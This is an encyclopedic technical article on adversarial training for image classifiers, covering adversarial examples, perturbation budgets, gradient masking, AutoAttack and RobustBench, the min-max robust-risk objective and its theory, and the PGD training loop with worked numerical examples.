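# Adversarial training: methods and limits

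## The problem adversarial training addresses and how its success is measured

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs altered to fool it. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) step by step until its answers fit a set of examples. In adversarial training, each step begins with an attack, which searches for the small alteration of each example that most increases the current model's error. The training then adjusts the weights to fit the altered examples. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the field's vocabulary and standard tests come from that work.

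### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and used optimization to find the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

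In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence. It classified the altered photograph, which looks the same to a person, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption under the same picture in a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*.

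The pattern of the shifts matters far more than their size. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time after Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a human could hardly read the images. Tailored changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation. A unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The shifts then add up and the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, whereas random shifts mostly cancel. An image has thousands of inputs, so n is large and the sum can change a lot while no single pixel changes visibly.

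### Threat models and budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and then "gibbon" would be the right answer. So a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know. In the white-box setting the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in the black-box setting they can only send it inputs and look at the outputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines what the attacker may change, and by how much, by attaching to each input a set of perturbations, meaning changes that the attacker may add to it. Usually the set contains every change whose size is at most a perturbation budget, written ε.

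Size here means a norm, a rule for reducing a list of changes to one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value in any pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The most common budget in this literature is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so one level becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower every value at once by up to the full eight levels. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Attacks clip the result to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, so a value of 3 can only become something from 0 to 11.

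An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes across the whole image. The usual budget is 0.5 for images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. Within it, an attacker could change a single number by half the full range, or change every number by a little over two levels. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every number by the full eight levels has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, which helps explain why models score higher under the ℓ2 budget.

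Researchers choose these budgets so that the correct label should survive any allowed change, which makes the budgets convenient but rather narrow. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within a norm bound.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

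Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Exact robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard (intractable in general, as far as anyone knows) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

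This procedure can overestimate a model's robustness but not underestimate it. A perturbation that changes the answer proves that the model is not robust on that input, but failure to find one may mean only that the attack was too weak. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

Reported robust accuracy can drop sharply under stronger attacks. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A standard set of four attacks reduced this to 18.50%. When they reran one of the four on the same network with 30 random starting points instead of one, it fell to 7.40%. A ranking based on the figures in the original papers would have placed this model above much more robust ones.

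### Gradient masking

Carelessness explains some weak attacks, but some defences also weaken attacks. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows what small change to each pixel would raise the model's loss (its measured error) fastest. In gradient masking, a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples still exist.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains the idea with a thought experiment. Take a classifier that outputs probabilities, such as "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", and change it to output only the word "airplane". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find adversarial examples. But the classifier still gets wrong every image it got wrong before. The attacker can train a similar model that has usable gradients and build adversarial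 examples against it, and these very often fool the original classifier too.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to have white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on broken gradients. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, some injected randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient exploded or vanished. Athalye and colleagues built an attack for each kind of breakage and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

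They also listed symptoms that should make a researcher suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more to work with;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success.

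These symptoms are good warning signs, but their absence is weak evidence that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences mask their gradients without showing the symptoms.

Masking can also happen by accident, simply because of the scale of a network's outputs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but pushes its confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. An attack that relies on that loss then makes no progress. Every developer chose and tuned their own attacks, and even papers that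 tried to follow the published evaluation guidelines made mistakes. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a fixed test with nothing to tune.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an input as lost if any one of them succeeds.

- APGD-CE is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD, an attack that takes many small gradient steps within the budget) that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
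- Targeted APGD-DLR takes the same kind of steps towards chosen wrong classes, with a loss that stays the same when the network's scores are rescaled.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, instead of the most damaging change within the budget.
- Square Attack is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with no gradient at all.

The battery works because its attacks are varied. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against APGD-CE and 0% against targeted APGD-DLR. For another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to about 20%. Croce and Hein ran the battery on 49 published models, excluding those with a random component, and measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

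Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores every entry with AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop at prediction time. These rules closely match the kinds of breakage that Athalye and colleagues had catalogued. They exist because no standard test is reliable on models that violate them, but they exclude whole families of defence. AutoAttack's figure remains an upper bound, so the leaderboard has a separate column for any lower figure from an attack tailored to the model. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more than the gradient attacks did, which is one of the symptoms listed above.

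The leaderboard's usual settings appear below. The counts and averages come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 images are the same small size as those in CIFAR-10 but cover 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
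|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

A robust accuracy means little without its row. The same network can look strong under one budget and weak under another.

### Neighbouring methods

Adversarial training resembles data augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted, flipped or noisy copies of the training images. But while augmentation uses changes that the model is likely to meet in ordinary use, adversarial training uses changes that would almost never occur by chance, and recomputes them as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training with random noise would work instead. On adversarially altered digits, a network with no special training had an error rate of 89.4%. Training with noise of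 the same maximum size as the adversarial changes made little difference, giving error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Certified defences aim to prove mathematically that no allowed change to a given input can flip the model's answer. The share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. The two bounds are sometimes close. Croce and Hein cite a model for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, while AutoAttack put it at no more than 93.96%. More often the proof covers far fewer inputs than the model really gets right, and in 2020 Croce and Hein judged certified defences not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Adversarial training provides no such proof. Its robustness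 is empirical, meaning that it is measured by how often the attacks tried so far fail.

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged. Some clean the input, for instance by removing noise, and others try to detect and flag adversarial examples. Cleaning is vulnerable because a good cleaner returns nearly the same image it received. Athalye and colleagues exploited this by running the image through the cleaner as usual and then computing the gradient as though the cleaner had done nothing. That approximation was good enough to reduce one denoising defence on ImageNet to 0% accuracy.

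### How adversarial training became the main defence

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples in 2013, mostly to improve ordinary accuracy. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of these examples into the training data for a small digit classifier. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best conventional technique they cite. But each example required a slow optimization. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes an adversarial example from a single gradient calculation.

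For a few years it was unclear whether adversarial training worked as well as it appeared to. In early 2017, OpenAI named adversarial training and defensive distillation as two defences that had offered significant protection. Defensive distillation trains a network on the class probabilities of an earlier one. The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) had already broken distillation, and OpenAI reported that both techniques accidentally masked gradients. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a sign of this masking in networks trained on FGSM examples, which resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones.

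The version that lasted came from Mądry and colleagues later that year. They defined the goal as low loss under the worst allowed perturbation, and trained on examples from PGD instead of the one-step attack. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. This modest figure held up in later tests. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking and measured 47%, in the same study that broke seven other defences. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04% in 2020, a loss of about three points, while several other defences lost thirty. The strongest models in that evaluation nearly all used variations of the same method. In 2026, Bunzel still described adversarial training as the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in his comparison reaches 75.28% at the same 8/255 budget.

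## Robust risk and the min-max objective

The goal that Mądry and colleagues set for adversarial training, low loss under the worst allowed perturbation, has an exact form. Write θ for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss. Ordinary training tries to minimize the risk, which is the average loss over the population that the data come from. Robust risk is the same average, taken after an attacker has replaced every input with its worst allowed alteration:

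ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over inputs and labels, δ is the change that the attacker adds, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes within 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimize ρ(θ). Finding the worst δ is the inner maximization, and adjusting the weights is the outer minimization.

Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks a separate change for each input, and does so after seeing the weights. If the loss counts mistakes (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), robust risk equals one minus the exact robust accuracy. But a count of mistakes has no useful gradient, so training uses the smoother cross-entropy loss instead.

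Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed around 1940 choosing the decision whose worst possible outcome is best. Robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics since the 1970s, applies the same rule to engineering designs and investment portfolios with uncertain inputs. The rule's main drawback is excessive caution, because one unlikely case can rule out a decision that does well everywhere else.

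The min-max form also organizes earlier work. FGSM is a crude one-step attempt at the inner maximization, and the objective reduces to training on FGSM examples if the loss is assumed to be linear in the input. If ρ(θ) is low, no attack within the budget can make the expected loss high, including attacks not yet invented, because the maximum covers all of them. However, nobody can compute that maximum for a deep network.

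### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and predicts +1 whenever its score w·x is positive. For the input x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) with label +1, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the prediction is correct.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does the most damage by lowering the two numbers with positive weights by ε and raising the one with a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, where 3.5 is the ℓ1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values). The logistic loss for a +1 label is log(1 + e^(−score)).

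| Budget ε | Worst input | Score | Robust loss | Ordinary loss plus ε × 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.455 | 0.691 |
| 0.3 | (0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | −0.15 | 0.771 | 1.391 |

At ε = 0.3 the score is negative and the classifier mislabels the input. The worst inputs in the table are exactly the ones FGSM would produce, by taking a full step along the sign of the gradient. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training*, derive that this is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on linear and logistic regression in general. Under an ℓ2 budget the score would fall by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w, which is about 2.29.

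The last column shows a more familiar technique, an ℓ1 penalty added to the loss to keep the weights small. Both approaches use ε‖w‖₁, but adversarial training subtracts it from the score, inside the logarithm, while the penalty adds it to the loss outside. The difference is largest for inputs that the model already classifies with a wide margin. If the same weights gave another input a score of 10, the attack at ε = 0.1 would reduce it to 9.65 and raise the loss by about 0.00002, whereas the penalty would still add 0.35. An ordinary penalty therefore keeps pushing the weights down even after the margins are wide enough for adversarial training to stop doing so. Goodfellow and colleagues drew this contrast in 2014.

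The derivative measures the strength of the push, which is always ε with the penalty but in adversarial training equals ε times the probability the model assigns to the wrong class on the altered input. In the table, this is about 0.37ε for the middle row and 0.54ε for the bottom row.

### Why training on the attack's output should work

Each training step treats the attack's output as a fixed example and takes an ordinary gradient step on it. It isn't obvious that this lowers robust risk, because the worst δ changes with the weights and the gradient step doesn't account for that change.

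The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on a single input. If exactly one δ attains the maximum, the gradient of φ is the ordinary gradient of the loss with that δ held fixed. Roughly, small movements of δ around a maximum don't change the loss to first order, so they can be ignored. In the linear example, differentiating the closed formula for the robust loss at ε = 0.1 gives (−0.110, −0.110, −0.183), the same as the ordinary gradient at the altered input (0.3, 0.3, 0.5).

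The argument from the theorem to the training procedure needs four premises:

- the set of allowed changes is compact, which for a set of images means closed and bounded;
- the loss varies smoothly with the weights;
- the attack finds a true maximum;
- only one change attains the maximum, or it does not matter which of several the attack returns.

The compactness condition is easy to meet because every norm budget satisfies it. It becomes a problem only when the attacker has a richer set of options. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) trains against a probability distribution of changes around each input, and the set of such distributions need not be compact. Its proof therefore needs extra assumptions to justify the same procedure of solving the inner problem first and then taking a gradient step.

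For most real networks, the loss is not smooth. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, which puts kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training will never land on one. This is reasonable but slightly hasty, because an attack picks its point by optimization, not at random. A version of the theorem covers losses with kinks, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that it still requires at least one truly optimal solution to the inner problem. In an example from that paper, using the wrong point gives a direction of zero, and training stalls even though the robust loss could still fall.

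Danskin's theorem requires a true maximum, which the attack doesn't strictly find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and justifies the method by its good results instead. Mądry and colleagues offer a partial fix. A local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The fix is weak because a step that lowers the loss inside the region may raise it for an allowed change outside it.

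Their experiments are more persuasive than the repair. They ran PGD, the multi-step attack, from 100,000 random starting points around each MNIST or CIFAR-10 image they tested. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledge that an isolated higher peak could still exist, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find it. Their CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell only slightly under AutoAttack, which is consistent with this.

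### The objection of Latorre and colleagues

The same experiment suggests that a typical image has many different worst changes, all about equally bad. The maxima that PGD found had similar losses but lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, in nearly perpendicular directions.

Mądry and colleagues thought that ties between maximizers were harmless. They derived a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximizer is a direction in which the worst-case loss φ falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. To prove it, Mądry and colleagues had established that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, and inferred that φ must fall when they move the opposite way. That inference is valid for a smooth function but not for a maximum of several functions, which can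 rise in both directions.

Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a small counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, where θ is a single weight and δ can take any value in [−1, 1]. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so the training step moves θ below zero and increases |θ|, however small the step. The worst-case loss has a kink at θ = 0, as does the ℓ1 norm in the linear example whenever a weight is zero.

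The problem also arises at points where, unlike at θ = 0, some step would lower the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights and two tied worst changes, and the gradients of the loss at these changes are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against (3, 1) lowers the loss at one change but raises it at the other, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step against (0, 1) lowers both. The vector (0, 1) is a weighted average of the two gradients, with weight one quarter on (3, 1) and three quarters on (−1, 1), and it is the shortest such average.

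To fix this, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes this kind of blend. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to text, describes it as generating a finite number of adversarial examples for each input, taking the gradient of the loss at each one, and solving for the combination that best approximates the steepest descent direction.

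Exact ties are rare in practice, because a worst-case loss of this kind has an ordinary gradient at almost every setting of the weights. But training steps have finite length, so a near-tie can cause the same problem if a step is long enough to cross it. Cevher's measurements suggest that near-ties are common, since perturbations from different starting points stay well apart while reaching similar losses. On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD training and improved robustness faster in the early stages. However, Latorre and colleagues admit that PGD training still does better on the networks people actually use, those with ReLU units and batch normalization (a standard rescaling of a network's internal values), and that current theory can't explain why.

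The objection therefore invalidates a proof but does little to weaken the case for training on the attack's output, which is mostly empirical. The adversarial loss falls steadily during training, and the resulting robustness has held up against stronger attacks.

### The worst distribution

In statistics, robust risk can also be interpreted through distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the worst data distribution within a set distance of the observed one. The distance measure determines what the attacker can do, and one such measure gives exactly the adversarial training objective.

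That choice is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. A plan for turning one distribution into another moves probability from old locations to new ones, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the farthest any probability has to move under the plan that keeps this maximum smallest. Suppose the distance is limited to ε, measured in the same norm as the perturbation budget, and labels may not change. If an attacker alters every input by at most ε, the altered data form a distribution within the limit. Conversely, any distribution within the limit comes from a plan that moves each input by at most ε, so its average loss can't exceed the average of the pointwise worst cases. The worst distribution and the pointwise worst case therefore give the same average loss, subject to some technical conditions.

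Other Wasserstein distances limit an average of how far the inputs move, instead of the maximum. With 100 inputs and a budget of 0.1, an ∞-Wasserstein attacker may move every input by 0.1. The 2-Wasserstein distance limits the root-mean-square movement, so an attacker could also leave 99 inputs alone and move the remaining one by 1.0. This attacker is at least as strong, because it can still do everything the ∞-Wasserstein attacker can. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, described adversarial training as a special case in this family and proposed training against the stronger attackers.

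*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) replaces the hard limit on perturbation size with a penalty. The attacker maximizes the loss minus γ times the squared distance moved. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough, the penalty's curvature outweighs the loss's, so the inner problem has a single peak that gradient ascent reliably finds. The attack therefore reaches a true and unique maximum, which Danskin's argument requires and ordinary adversarial training does not guarantee. However, a large γ permits only small perturbations, and the smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks.

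Another family of methods measures distance with an f-divergence, which compares how much probability two distributions assign to the same points. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here the attacker reweights the inputs without changing them. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, write this as a maximum over weights πᵢ of the weighted sum of the losses, with a KL limit or penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values. With a penalty of strength τ and equal starting weights, the optimal πᵢ is proportional to e^(lossᵢ/τ). For τ = 1, two examples with losses of 0.341 and 0.771 would get weights of 39% and 61%.

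Reweighting alone can't produce the altered panda photograph, because a distribution that puts any probability on an image outside the training data has infinite KL divergence from that data. Reweighting is better suited to unbalanced data, where some classes or sources are rare and the model performs poorly on them. Even there, Feoktistov and colleagues warn that jumping straight to the exact weights can overfit outliers, and that early in training a high loss may only mean that the model hasn't learned much yet. Their optimizer, ALSO, shifts the weights gradually. They prove that it converges for smooth non-convex losses, and report that it beat both ordinary training and earlier reweighting methods on several tasks, including robust training against adversarial attacks.

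### The game between model and attacker

The min-max objective can also be viewed as a two-player zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the model loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by switching alone. An equilibrium is pure if both players make a definite choice, and mixed if they choose at random with fixed probabilities.

Pure equilibria can fail to exist. Suppose the attacker can move an input to point a or point b, and the developer has only two classifiers to choose from, one wrong only at a and the other wrong only at b. Whichever side commits first always loses, so no pair of definite choices is stable. If both sides choose by tossing a fair coin, the model errs half the time and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

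Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization Matters*, proved that their version of the adversarial game has no equilibrium when classifier and attacker are both deterministic, and that under mild conditions on the data a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that when both sides can randomize, the value of the game is the same whichever side moves first, and approximate equilibria always exist. These results give a reason to randomize, but only against an attacker who can't see the outcome of the random draw. They also have little relevance to the published rankings, since RobustBench excludes randomized models.

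Even where a pure equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features. The game has exactly one pure equilibrium, which is provably robust, but if the attacker and classifier take turns giving their best reply to each other's last move, the process may never settle. Cevher's one-weight loss θδ behaves the same way if θ, like δ, must stay between −1 and 1. The classifier's best reply to δ = 1 is θ = −1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, the classifier switches to θ = 1, and the cycle repeats forever without reaching the equilibrium at zero. Practical adversarial training takes small steps instead of full best replies, which should reduce the cycling but may not eliminate it.

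Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the zero-sum form itself because it replaces the count of mistakes with the cross-entropy loss for both the model and the attacker. This replacement is sound for the model, which minimizes the loss. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never below the count of mistakes, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on mistakes. But the attacker maximizes the loss, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee more mistakes.

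With three or more classes, the perturbation that gives the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error, even when another perturbation does. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.40 and the two others with 0.30 each, while another leaves the true class with 0.45 and gives a single wrong class 0.53. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so it is higher under the first perturbation (0.92 against 0.80). But the model classifies the input correctly under the first and misclassifies it under the second. With only two classes, as in the linear example, a perturbation that causes an error always gives a higher cross-entropy than one that doesn't.

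Robey and colleagues therefore give the model and the attacker different objectives. The model still minimizes cross-entropy, but the attacker maximizes the margin, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the true class. A perturbation that maximizes the margin also maximizes the number of mistakes. In their method, BETA (best targeted attack), the attacker searches for the best perturbation towards each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. The model then trains on that example. With ten classes, this requires nine searches per input instead of one. Cevher's learning curves for BETA show no robust overfitting, which is the drop in robust test accuracy that occurs late in ordinary PGD training.

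### What the convergence proofs assume

It is hard to prove that adversarial training converges because the loss is non-convex in the weights, so it can have many separate local minima, and because nobody can solve the inner maximization problem exactly. Most existing proofs assume that one or both of these difficulties are absent.

Assuming a near-exact attack, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, prove convergence to a point where the gradient of the robust loss is small, with an error that depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem. The proof requires the loss to have a single well-shaped peak as a function of the perturbation, which is hard to reconcile with the many scattered maxima that Mądry and colleagues found.

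Another approach assumes an extremely wide network. The weights of such a network hardly move from their random starting values during training, so its output is almost linear in the weights and the robust loss is nearly convex. The objection of Latorre and colleagues matters much less here, because the weights approach the minimum of a convex worst-case loss if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, even though a single step may still raise the loss. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to prove that training reaches a low loss against the attack it trains on. However, the proof required a width that grew exponentially with the input dimension, which is impractical for images. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced the requirement to polynomial width and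 extended the proof to ReLU units. Both guarantees cover only the loss on the training data, not on new images.

Mianjy and Arora drop the width assumption in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*. Their proof covers two-layer networks of any width and any starting weights, but it assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes. They also change the attack by reflecting the usual loss about the origin, which turns an upper bound on the number of mistakes into a lower bound, and use PGD to maximize that bound. This is another way to answer Robey and colleagues' complaint, since raising a lower bound raises the minimum possible number of mistakes. Haldar and Song replace the attack with a second neural network that learns to output the perturbation directly, and derive how fast the adversarial loss converges as the number of training examples grows.

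More recent theory follows the whole course of training in models simple enough to solve. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses linear models and related models such as logistic regression, trained on one fresh example at a time under an ℓ2 budget. The data come from one or two Gaussian distributions, and the inner maximum has a closed form, so the analysis doesn't need to idealize the attack or the width of the network. As the input dimension grows, the learning curve becomes deterministic and follows a set of differential equations.

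For least squares with a single cluster of data, Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimizer of the robust risk, whereas some constant rates do in ordinary noiseless least squares. At the minimizer of the ordinary problem, every example fits perfectly and the gradients vanish. Under attack, every example still has some loss at the minimizer, so each update moves the weights away from it. This may partly explain why adversarial training is so sensitive to its learning-rate schedule, though the result concerns a far simpler model than a deep network.

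Sabelli also extends the comparison between adversarial training and penalties on the weights. If r is the error on an unaltered example, the worst-case squared error is (|r| + ε‖w‖)², which expands to r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖². The middle term makes the penalty on the weights depend on the current error. Up to constant factors, adversarial training behaves like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty that both change with the error. When training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed ℓ2 penalty, set here to the final value of the changing penalty.

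## The attack inside the training loop

Danskin's theorem requires the worst allowed perturbation, but in practice training uses whatever an attack can find in a few gradient steps. FGSM takes one step that uses the whole budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each number in the image, giving the slope of the loss in that number. The sign function reduces each slope to +1 or −1, so every value moves by exactly ε. PGD takes several smaller steps of size α and corrects the result after each one:

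xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget this is clipping, so with a budget of eight levels, a pixel value that began at 120 and has reached 129 goes back to 128.

### The training algorithm

PGD adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, repeats these steps:

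1. Draw a mini-batch of training images with their labels, often 128 at a time.
2. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value in every image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered images.
4. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Clip every value to within ε of its original and to the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken K steps.
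7. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the finished images, and update the weights.
8. Return to step 1 with a new mini-batch, which the attack now alters against the new weights.

Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as standard training.

In an earlier version of the loop, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered only some of the images in each mini-batch and set the number and weight of the altered images separately. They found that mixing clean and altered images was important for training on ImageNet with batch normalization. Mądry and colleagues train on altered images alone, following the min-max objective.

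### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number, the attacker may change it by any δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is sin(3δ). The true maximum is 1, at δ ≈ 0.524. At δ = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1. By then the loss has risen to its peak and fallen again to 0.14. PGD with steps of 0.25, also starting from zero, does much better:

| Step | δ | Loss | Slope |
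|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.682 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.778 | −1.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.21 |

After the second step, PGD alternates between 0.50 and 0.75 forever, because its step size is too large to land on the peak. An attack that returns its last point instead of its best would give 0.778 if it stopped after any odd number of steps from three up.

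The result also depends on the starting point. Below δ = −0.524, the loss rises as δ decreases, so PGD moves to the edge at δ = −1, where the loss is −0.14. About 24% of random starts end there. A second random start would usually solve the problem, since both would fail only about 6% of the time.

### Evidence that the inner problem is tractable

A deep network's loss could in principle have many poor local maxima that trap an attack, and earlier researchers had concluded that the inner maximization was intractable and used one-step approximations instead. The main evidence against this view comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted the attack 100,000 times per image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They tested five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. In separate runs, the loss levelled off after only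 a few steps. The restart test was very thorough for these ten images, but it is weaker evidence about images in general.

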